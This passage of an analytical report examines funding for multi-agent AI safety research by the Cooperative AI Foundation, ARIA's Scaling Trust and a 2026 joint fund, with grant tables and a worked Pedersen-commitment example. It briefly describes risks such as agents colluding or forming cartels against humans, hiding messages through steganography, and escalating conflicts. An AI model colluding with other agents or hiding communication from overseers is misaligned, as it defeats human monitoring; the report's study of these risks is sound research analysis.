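| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception or failed deals | A buyer's agent cannot tell good data from junk |
| Network effects | A small change in who deals with whom alters the whole group's behaviour | One supplier's faulty data reaches hundreds of firms |
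| Selection pressures | Training or users' choices favour bad behaviour | Customers switch to the agents that bargain most ruthlessly |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents react to one another in a loop | Two agents answer each delay with a longer one |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make credible promises | Both sides turn down a deal that would help them |
| Emergent agency | A group acquires abilities or goals that no member has | Several agents each do a harmless part of a harmful task |
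| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers | A malicious message spreads from agent to agent |

Good individual agents do not remove these risks. If each agent in a chain of 100 passes on information correctly 99% of the time, the information gets through the whole chain correctly only about 37% of the time.

Verification had no heading of its own in the 2020 agenda, but this approach gives it a clearer role. Checks between agents could reduce at least three of the seven risks: information asymmetries, problems of commitment and trust, and attacks on groups of agents. Hammond and colleagues recommend "secure protocols for trusted agent interactions" and suggest privacy-preserving monitoring and mutual simulation as ways to improve trust.

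They are warier of commitment. Their examples of what can go wrong include threats and mistaken commitments as well as promises that nobody believes, and one of their research directions is limiting agents' power to commit. For instance, an agent that has bound itself to sabotage a partner unless the partner pays may have to carry out the threat even after learning that the partner has no money.

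The change began before the report was published. In 2024, the foundation described its aim as understanding and controlling cooperation, and the eight areas in its 2025 call included collusion, networks of agents and security. Starting from failures also makes some research easier to justify, because researchers have to show that a project would prevent a particular harm, rather than that a general ability does more good than harm. But a method that prevents one failure can cause another. For example, a private channel may let two agents exchange sensitive facts safely but also help them fix prices.

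### A small grant for international security

In 2025, the foundation gave 373,000 Swedish kronor (roughly $38,000) to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) to study the risks that interacting AI agents may pose to international peace and security. The study was meant to raise awareness among diplomats and help design a possible larger project on governance.

In an essay funded by the grant, Vincent Boulanin and two colleagues at SIPRI describe how two states' cybersecurity agents might escalate a conflict. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into the other state's network, while the defending agent learns that striking back protects its own network better than passive defence. Each then gives the other a reason to escalate, even if both are doing what their owners asked.

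Boulanin and colleagues point out that testing for such problems requires agents from different laboratories, and that no framework required or enabled laboratories to test their agents together. They propose secure, neutral "sandboxes", which bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union could help coordinate. They also want norms for how agents treat one another. These proposals concern testing and governance, so the grant does not count towards any of the three aims, though a neutral test site would be useful for trying out verification methods.

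### The argument behind Scaling Trust

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body, has committed nearly £50 million to Scaling Trust. That is more than four times the $15 million the foundation started with, at typical exchange rates.

Alex Obadia and Nicola Greco set out the programme's reasoning in ARIA's *Scaling Trust* (2026). They start from transaction costs, the time and money people spend on finding someone to deal with, negotiating terms and enforcing them. AI agents could reduce these costs enough to make agreements worthwhile that nobody would bother with today. In one example, a delivery vehicle's agent pays residents' agents two pence for the pollution it brings into their street, a sum too small to justify people drafting a contract.

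Other agreements are impossible today, however much the parties are willing to spend. A lender can promise to delete a customer's financial history after making a decision, but the customer has no way to check. Obadia and Greco want agents to be able to prove that they have kept such a promise.

Obadia and Greco propose two sets of tools. Programmable cryptography includes methods for computing on encrypted data and for proving that a computation was done correctly, but it is still too slow for many uses. Secure hardware offers similar functions and is already practical, but its guarantees are weaker. Obadia and Greco therefore suggest using hardware where little is at stake, and cryptography for more important tasks that are simple or can tolerate the delay.

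Either tool could help a firm show that its published program actually chose its move, a problem that the theorists at Carnegie Mellon left open. A proof of computation would show this, and it would be much easier to produce for a short program such as FairBot than for a large language model.

The programme has three tracks. One pays for open-source tools, another for fundamental research, and the third for the Arena, a series of competitions with multi-million-pound prize funds. The tools are supposed to cover four tasks:

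1. **Gathering requirements.** The agent turns its user's vague wishes into a precise security policy, such as "reveal totals but no individual records".
2. **Negotiating.** Two agents combine their policies into one that both accept.
3. **Reasoning about security.** The agents choose or design a protocol that carries out the shared policy.
4. **Reporting.** Each agent gives its user a short account of what happened that the user can check.

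For the third task, Obadia and Greco describe a possible design with three tools. The first writes a protocol as if both sides had a trusted third party, the second replaces the third party with cryptography, and the third turns the result into working software. The agents get some of the benefits of a mediator without having to trust one. Scaling Trust has little room for mediation itself because its stated goal is to let agents make contracts "without intermediaries".

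### Can coordination wait for alignment?

Obadia and Greco believe researchers can work on coordination separately from intelligence and alignment, and make progress even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. This is plausible for verification, because a mathematical check on a proof gives the same result whether or not the agent that produced it is honest. It is less convincing for the first of the four tasks, because an agent that has misunderstood its user can produce a valid proof that it followed a policy the user did not want. Obadia and Greco themselves ask how to avoid losing control through badly specified goals.

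They also list ways the programme could do harm. Agents that know cryptography might use it to form cartels against humans, and making the physical world easier to verify could also make surveillance easier. The collusion risk is particularly hard to separate from the benefits. Obadia and Greco include steganography, which means hiding messages inside innocent-looking ones, among the special abilities that could let agents interact in new ways, while Hammond and colleagues list it as an example of collusion.

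In the Arena, agents earn one score for completing their tasks and another for respecting their security policies. Some entrants will play as attackers, whose only goal is to make other agents break their policies. Their attacks should expose weaknesses that would not appear among friendly partners. But neither score measures how the partner fared, so an agent could do well on both by keeping every secret and negotiating an unfair deal. The Melting Pot contests had a similar gap.

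Game theory could help close this gap, but Obadia and Greco moved it from their core research areas to an appendix in February 2026. They still cite Conitzer and Oesterheld's agenda and thank Hammond for his contributions. ARIA is therefore funding the kind of reliable check that the Carnegie Mellon theorems assume, but giving less priority to working out which agreements such checks will produce.

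### Proving a total without revealing its parts

Obadia and Greco give the example of a patient who lets a researcher verify something about a health record without handing it over. Cryptographers have many ways to do this. One of the simplest uses a Pedersen commitment, which fixes a number while keeping it secret. "Seal" is a clearer name for it here, because it does not bind anyone to a future action.

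Suppose firm B wants to prove that three batches of data contain three faulty records in total, without revealing how many are in each batch. The two firms first agree on the numbers 2, 3 and 23.

1. Firm B counts the faults in each batch and finds 1, 0 and 2. It also picks a secret random number for each batch, say 3, 5 and 6.
2. For a batch with *m* faults and random number *r*, it calculates 2^*m* × 3^*r*, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The first batch gives 2 × 27 = 54, which leaves 8. The other two give 13 and 18. Firm B sends these three seals to firm A.
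3. Firm A multiplies the seals. 8 × 13 × 18 = 1,872, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23.
4. Firm B reveals only two totals: 3 faults, and 14 for the random numbers.
5. Firm A calculates 2^3 × 3^14 and divides by 23. The remainder is again 9, so the claimed total matches the seals.

The method works because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Each seal hides its count because any count could have produced it. For example, a batch with no faults and a random number of 10 would also have produced the seal 8.

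With numbers this small, firm B could use that fact to claim a different count later. Real systems use far larger numbers, chosen so that nobody knows a practical way to find a second count that fits a given seal. They also need a proof that no count is negative. Otherwise, firm B could seal "−2 faults" for one batch to hide two faults in another.

Even then, the proof shows only that the total matches the numbers firm B sealed, and firm B may have lied about the counts from the start. To guard against this, firm A can choose some batches at random after receiving the seals and ask to inspect them. In the data-sharing game, firm B no longer gains by cheating once the chance of detection reaches 1/2. If one of three counts is false, inspecting one batch gives a chance of only 1/3, so firm A would have to inspect two of the three, and firm B would lose most of its privacy. If 5 of 100 counts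 are false, inspecting 13 batches is enough to reach 1/2. Random inspection therefore protects privacy best when there are many batches and more than one or two counts are false.

### ARIA's first awards

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects to build tools and describes two teams working on fundamental theory. According to *ARIA Scaling Trust*, a notice of an earlier call, tool projects could receive £200,000 to £2 million each and research centres £2 million to £3 million each. If all seven tool projects receive amounts in that range for tools, their total will be £1.4 million to £14 million.

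The table sorts the awards by the aim they seem to serve, judging mainly by their titles and ARIA's short descriptions.

| Closest aim | Awards |
|---|---|
| Verification | Watermarks in robots' movements (Amanda Prorok, Cambridge); manufacturing data for cyber-physical trust (Matta); auditing and verifying cryptographic protocols (RDI Foundation); AI models that prove their own answers (theory) |
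| Secure protocols that could support verification or commitment | Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (Cambridge and the SINE Foundation); a security reasoner for agents (Edinburgh); automated protocol design (Institute for Decentralized AI) |
| Mediation | None |
| Other or unclear | Building confidentiality into AI (theory); Project HAMMER (Multiscalar Intelligence) |

The two physical projects address the weakness in firm B's proof, which is that cryptography cannot show whether a number was true when someone entered it. Prorok's project aims to certify the policy that controls a robot by hiding a watermark in the robot's movements. The work on "self-proving" models more closely resembles firm B's proof. These models learn to produce evidence with each answer, so that a user can check the answer without trusting the model.

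No award is clearly about commitment alone, although a protocol that releases a payment only after a valid proof would serve both commitment and verification. The list of awards will grow. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a rolling call that offers £100,000 to £3 million per team, with the next cut-off on 31 October 2026.

### The joint fund of June 2026

On 11 June 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind, ARIA and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation that supports science and technology. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, also supported the fund. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the main reason for it: most safety evaluations test models in isolation, even though millions of agents from different organisations may soon be interacting.

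Researchers could apply for grants of up to $300,000 or between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to two years. The fund could pay for ten projects at $1 million each or 33 at $300,000 each. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, reviewers would also ask whether a project addressed a problem that commercial interests were unlikely to solve.

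The full call, Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four areas. The first covers realistic test environments in which agents built on leading models use tools, remember past events and interact over long periods. The funders stressed this area because they thought researchers would need such environments to compare results in the other three. The second covers the science of agent networks, including how a group's behaviour depends on its members and when that behaviour changes abruptly. The third is agent infrastructure, and the fourth covers ways to monitor groups of deployed agents and limit the harm they cause.

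Agent infrastructure means the shared systems through which agents deal with one another. The call divides it into four topics:

- **Identity** includes IDs that still work when someone copies, modifies or merges agents, and ways for a platform to decide which agents to admit.
- **Verifiable attributes and actions** include proofs of what an agent owns, may do or has produced. Where the information is sensitive, the funders suggest zero-knowledge techniques, which prove a claim without revealing anything else.
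- **Reputation and disputes** include records that resist manipulation, and procedures for when an agreement breaks down.
- **Commitments and delegation** include credible promises that need no outside enforcer. An agent might hand a decision to a simpler agent whose code its partner can check, an idea the funders trace to Tennenholtz's work on program games.

These topics depend on one another. In the data-sharing game, an agent that cheats a trusting partner gets 5 instead of 3. If returning under a new name reduces its payoff by less than 2, it can cheat every newcomer it meets and still come out ahead. A reputation system therefore needs identities that are difficult to replace. This is harder to achieve with AI agents than with people, because an operator can make a thousand copies of an agent in moments, and because holding a secret key doesn't prove that nobody has altered the agent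 since it earned its reputation.

The funders mainly want researchers to test and strengthen existing infrastructure. They argue that companies are quickly adopting protocols such as A2A, which Google introduced in 2025, with more attention to usefulness than to security. A protocol becomes difficult to replace once many companies depend on it, so it makes sense to test popular ones now. But if a protocol lacks a way to prove what an agent has done, testing may only confirm that gap. ARIA's programme complements this approach because ARIA is more willing to fund new tools.

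### What the joint fund leaves out

Commitment and verification each have their own topic in the joint call, but mediation does not. The funders explicitly excluded AI that helps people negotiate, mediate or run democratic institutions, which rules out work like the two Harvard projects described in the previous section. A mediator for AI agents might qualify as dispute resolution or mechanism design, but solutions that depend on one party controlling all the agents are out of scope.

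The funders also excluded work that mainly improves agents' capabilities, including their "general cooperative capabilities", unless it has a clear safety purpose. This is a change for the foundation, which began with a mission to improve cooperative intelligence. The funders would not pay for methods to make an individual agent more cooperative if the researchers test only that agent or pairs of agents.

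The funders also excluded work on simple games, unless applicants have a credible way to extend their results to language-model agents with tools and memory in realistic settings. Much of the published research on program equilibrium and opponent shaping would not qualify. CoopEval's comparison of contracts and mediators probably wouldn't either, even though it used language models. Theorists working on commitment would have to show that their results hold for real agents. The funders also ruled out standard solutions, such as blockchain identities, unless applicants adapt them to agents that can be copied.

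These restrictions apply to the joint fund, not to everything the foundation supports. The funders said they left out some topics because other programmes were already pursuing them.

Applications closed in August, and the funders planned to notify applicants in autumn 2026. By October, the Cooperative AI Foundation had not announced any awards on its blog, so there were no funded projects to classify by aim. The call sets no minimum for any of the four areas, so reviewers could spend most of the $10 million on test environments. It also does not specify how much each partner will contribute. Different partners may fund different projects, so an award for verification would not necessarily come from the foundation's own money.

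## The published grants counted against the three aims

By July 2025, the foundation had published details of 17 research grants, 12 of them in the Cooperative AI Foundation's list of December 2024. How much of the money went to commitment, verification and mediation depends on how we sort the grants, so the rule has to come first:

- **Strict:** a grant counts if one of the three aims is what the researchers are studying.
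- **Wide:** a grant also counts if one of the three aims is a substantial part of a project on something else.
- **Other codes:** the remaining grants go under measurement (benchmarks, metrics and studies of how AI systems or people behave towards others, and why), multi-agent learning, or governance.

Only two grants meet the strict test: the one for Conitzer's laboratory, FOCAL, and the one for Gerstgrasser and Parkes's work on leaders that commit first. Three more meet the wide test. Halpern planned ways to make agents' signals reliable, Procaccia's rules combine the wishes of people who disagree, and Doshi-Velez's software may help mediators. Hatz's grant is borderline because making credible commitments is among the abilities she studies. It counts under measurement here because she aims to measure those abilities, not improve them.

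### The 17 grants

Eleven grants are in dollars and total $3,086,800. The other six are in pounds, euros or Swedish kronor. The pound and euro rates come from the audited accounts in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), which lists Stanford's $500,000 as £392,695 and Bonn's €172,000 as £149,122. That gives about $1.273 to the pound and $1.104 to the euro. The foundation had not yet made its two grants in kronor, so the table assumes 9.8 kronor to the dollar. Those two grants are less than 3% of the total, so a somewhat different rate would hardly change it.

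| Recipient | Sum | In dollars | Years | Main subject | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conitzer (FOCAL), Carnegie Mellon | $500,000 | 500,000 | 2021–2025 | Game theory for software agents | Commitment (strict) |
| Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, Oxford | £166,370 | 212,000 | 2021–2023 | Learning among other learners | Multi-agent learning |
| Hadfield-Menell, MIT | $134,175 | 134,000 | 2023–2024 | Melting Pot contest | Measurement |
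| Khan, University College London | £10,000 | 13,000 | 2023 | Opponent shaping | Multi-agent learning |
| Halpern, Cornell | $123,682 | 124,000 | 2023–2025 | Intention and reliable signals | Verification and commitment (wide) |
| Barfuss, Bonn | €172,000 | 190,000 | 2023–2025 | Cooperation in large groups | Multi-agent learning |
| Jaques and Levine, Washington and Berkeley | $450,000 | 450,000 | 2023–2025 | Language models in conversation | Measurement |
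| Gerstgrasser and Parkes, Harvard | $140,000 | 140,000 | 2024 | Agents that commit first | Commitment (strict) |
| Procaccia, Harvard | $233,264 | 233,000 | 2024–2025 | Combining people's preferences | Mediation (wide) |
| Gerstenberg and Sadigh, Stanford | $500,000 | 500,000 | 2024–2025 | Judgements of help and hindrance | Measurement |
| Chakraborty and Wellman, Michigan | $347,424 | 347,000 | 2024–2026 | Metrics of cooperation | Measurement |
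| Kleiman-Weiner, Washington | $293,574 | 294,000 | 2024–2026 | How cooperative norms emerge | Measurement |
| Vinitsky, New York University | $150,974 | 151,000 | 2024–2025 | Adapting to unfamiliar partners | Multi-agent learning |
| Doshi-Velez, Harvard | $213,707 | 214,000 | 2024–2027 | Support for humanitarian negotiators | Mediation (wide) |
| Taylor, Center on Long-Term Risk | £74,344 | 95,000 | 2025–2026 | How models acquire goals such as spite | Measurement |
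| Hatz, Uppsala | 639,830 kronor | 65,000 | 2025–2026 | Coercive capabilities | Measurement |
| SIPRI | 373,000 kronor | 38,000 | 2025 | Agents and international security | Governance |

Most of these sums match the accounts. For example, the £293,158 booked for Harvard in 2023 equals Procaccia's grant plus Gerstgrasser and Parkes's at the rate above. Cornell is an exception. The foundation booked £194,277 there, twice the published $123,682 at the same rate. Halpern's project runs from 2023 to 2025, so the published figure may be for one year.

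### The shares

| Code | Number of grants | Money | Share of grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three aims, strict | 2 | $640,000 | 12% | 17% |
| The three aims, wide test only | 3 | $571,000 | 18% | 15% |
| Measurement | 7 | $1,885,000 | 41% | 51% |
| Multi-agent learning | 4 | $565,000 | 24% | 15% |
| Governance | 1 | $38,000 | 6% | 1% |
| **Total** | **17** | **$3,699,000** | **100%** | **100%** |

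On the wide test, five grants and 33% of the money went to the three aims. Measurement received about three times as much as the three aims did on the strict test, and more than three times as much as multi-agent learning. All of the money counted on the strict test went to commitment. The two mediation grants count only on the wide test, and no grant had verification as its main subject.

These figures depend on a few decisions about what to count. The next table changes one decision at a time.

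| Change | Strict share | Wide share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 33% |
| Count only the 11 dollar grants | 21% | 39% |
| Use the larger sum in the accounts for Halpern | 17% | 35% |
| Move Hatz's grant to the wide group | 17% | 34% |
| Move Procaccia's grant out of the wide group | 17% | 26% |
| Treat FOCAL as general game theory | 4% | 19% |
| Add the donor's $3 million gift to FOCAL | 54% | 63% |

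Among the dollar grants alone, the four research grants for measurement make up 52% of the money, or 56% with the Melting Pot contest.

The classification of one laboratory, FOCAL, affects the result more than all the other borderline cases combined. If FOCAL's work counts as general theory, the foundation spent almost nothing on the strict aims. If the donor's separate gift is counted too, more than half the money went to those aims. The foundation did not choose to make that gift, but a researcher asking whether research on commitment lacked funding should include it, because $3 million is more than four fifths of the total in the table.

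The table also leaves out four 2025 grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation had not yet described. At the reported median of about £150,000 each, they would add roughly $760,000. The strict share would then be 31% if all four were for commitment, verification or mediation, and 14% if none were. If all four were for those purposes and each was worth $500,000, the largest sum in the table, the share would still rise only to 46%.

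### Money outside the table

The foundation pays for more than research grants. The Charity Commission's *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, the official record for English and Welsh charities, lists total spending of about £4.17 million up to the end of 2024. According to the accounts, which for 2022 cover only July to December, about £2.85 million of this went to grants of all kinds. Most of the rest paid for staff and events.

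The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024) lists £278,142 for doctoral fellowships, or 27% of all grants. Eight of the first 16 fellows received full funding, and the other eight smaller benefits. The table leaves fellowships out because a fellow can change topic and keep the money. It also omits £14,533 for PIBBSS and £54,544 for MATS. Converted to dollars, the MATS figure is about twice the $34,147 that the foundation published for its two scholars, so the published sum may have been for each scholar.

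The joint fund of 2026 needs a separate count because the partners have not said who will pay for what, and adding the fund to the table would mix grants made under different rules. The fund is worth up to $10 million, 2.7 times the total in the table, and has made no awards so far. A single $1 million award for a commitment device would double the strict share to 35% if it counted as the foundation's money.

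### Before and after the open call

The accounts also show that the foundation had committed money to ten of the 17 projects by the end of 2023, before it had judged any proposals from its open call. In 2024, it recorded grants to Michigan, Washington and Harvard that match the projects of Chakraborty and Wellman, Kleiman-Weiner, and Doshi-Velez, respectively. These were probably the three winners of that year's call. The other four grants came later.

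| Code | Ten grants to the end of 2023 ($2.50 million) | Seven later grants ($1.20 million) |
|---|---|---|
| The three aims, strict | 26% | 0% |
| The three aims, wide test only | 14% | 18% |
| Measurement | 43% | 67% |
| Multi-agent learning | 17% | 13% |
| Governance | 0% | 3% |

The strict aims received more support when the foundation chose researchers without an open competition. After it began advertising, none of its published grants went to those aims, although the four undescribed grants could change that. Measurement was already the largest category in the early period, so the later grants strengthened an existing preference.

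### Against the two baselines

Of the 2020 agenda's four headings, commitment received 17% of the money and institutions received about 14%, if Kleiman-Weiner's work on norms and Procaccia's on group decisions both count as research on institutions. Together the two received just under a third, compared with half under an even split. The funding was lopsided, but it did not depart from the agenda, which set no shares.

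The grants fit more closely when compared with what the foundation had told applicants by the time of each grant. Benchmarks and metrics were its most concrete request from the start, and measurement received 43% of the early money. In 2025 the foundation gave priority to evaluating capabilities and propensities, and two of the three published grants that began that year were for such work. Multi-agent learning fits least well, because the foundation's own test of neglectedness should have made it hesitate to fund that work. It spent 15% of the money there, which is modest for such a busy field.

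### Why measurement received the most

The three aims may have attracted too few good proposals. The Cooperative AI Foundation received just over 350 applications in 2024 and funded three. It had money to fund more. Its plans for the year allowed up to £1.57 million for new research funding, including any fellowships, but it booked £1.03 million and ended 2024 with £3.96 million in the bank. Good proposals were therefore in short supply overall, but these figures cover every topic together, and nobody has published how many applicants wanted to work on commitment, verification or mediation.

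The awards are too few to fill that gap. Suppose a tenth of the fundable proposals after 2023 met the strict test, and the foundation picked seven winners without regard to topic. The chance that none of the seven met the test would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If a quarter of the proposals met it, the chance would still be about 13%. Seven grants with no strict winner are therefore compatible with either indifference to topic or a preference for measurement.

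A funder also has some control over a shortage of applicants. The foundation found Conitzer without holding a competition and helped him start a group. None of the published grants did the same for a verification specialist.

Caution about dual use cannot explain why verification got so little. On its mission page, the Cooperative AI Foundation warns about commitment but not about verification or mediation, so a funder worried mainly about misuse would have moved money from commitment to the other two aims. Instead, commitment received all of the strict money. The foundation also gave about $225,000 to two projects that supported opponent shaping, which is dual-use as well. Caution probably did contribute to Hatz's grant, and it may have made tests look safer than devices.

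There is better evidence that the foundation wanted benchmarks, since it said so before making most of the grants. This would also explain why measurement received the largest share in the early period, when the foundation could approach whomever it liked. It is harder to reconcile with the money left unspent in 2024, which could have paid for a verification project as well.

Staff time may have been a tighter limit than money. The Cooperative AI Foundation had an average of six employees in 2024, and in its review of that year it expected its technical staff's capacity to remain a serious constraint in early 2025. If staff can help only a few applicants improve their proposals, a stated priority can affect which proposals are funded even when there is money for everyone. This would matter most from 2025, when staff took over the final recommendations and planned to favour the two evaluation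 areas in their feedback.

The arrival of capable language models helps to explain the timing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's summaries of the ten early grants mention language models only for Jaques and Levine's project, which received 18% of the money in that group. Its summaries of the seven later grants mention them for three projects, which together received 71% of the money in theirs. Before it chose the 2024 winners, the foundation had said in its plans for that year that it would take a leading role in research on evaluating these models' cooperative abilities and "dispositions".

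Language models explain only some of the work counted under measurement. The Stanford project, which ties for the largest grant in the table, studies how people judge simulated agents, and the Melting Pot contest used small game worlds. The foundation also did not have to choose measurement because of the new models. They made verification more urgent too, because a company may soon have to deal with agents whose workings it cannot inspect. CoopEval's tests of contracts and mediators show that work on the three aims could use the new models as readily as a general benchmark could.

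The advisers' own fields probably do not explain the low strict share. The four grants to people who are now advisers or affiliates total $1.17 million, or 32% of the money, counting in full the grant that Jaques shares with Levine. Of that $1.17 million, 43% went to commitment, through FOCAL. Without these four grants, the strict share would be only about 6%. The foundation's circle of advisers was still informal in 2023, and some members were not due to take official roles until 2024, so a formal committee of advisers rewarding its own members cannot explain the early grants.

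Advisers could still have influenced other people's grants through the committee that made recommendations, but they did not make the final decisions. According to the 2023 accounts, trustees decided on grants above £200,000 and the two executives on smaller ones. In the 2024 accounts, the limit is £50,000, so all three of the likely winners that year needed the trustees' approval. If the advisers had mainly wanted to promote their own subjects, multi-agent learning should have received a share above 15%, since several of them work on it. Their expertise may matter more for verification. None of the seven listed advisers works mainly in cryptography, so a proposal in that field would have had fewer natural supporters.

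### What titles cannot show

Each code assigns a grant's full amount to one purpose. FOCAL's $500,000 also supported workshops, online seminars and a visitor programme, so less than the full sum went to research on commitment. The count also misses some relevant work. Procaccia's group later studied how minorities can veto a group statement, which is closer to mediation than his original grant was. CoopEval, which the foundation partly funded, has no row in the table.

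Money is also an uneven measure of effort. The average measurement grant was about $269,000, compared with $181,000 for the other ten grants. Experiments with human participants and repeated tests of language models are expensive, whereas a theorist may need little beyond a salary. Measurement's share of the number of grants (41%) may therefore reflect the foundation's attention to it better than its share of the money (51%).
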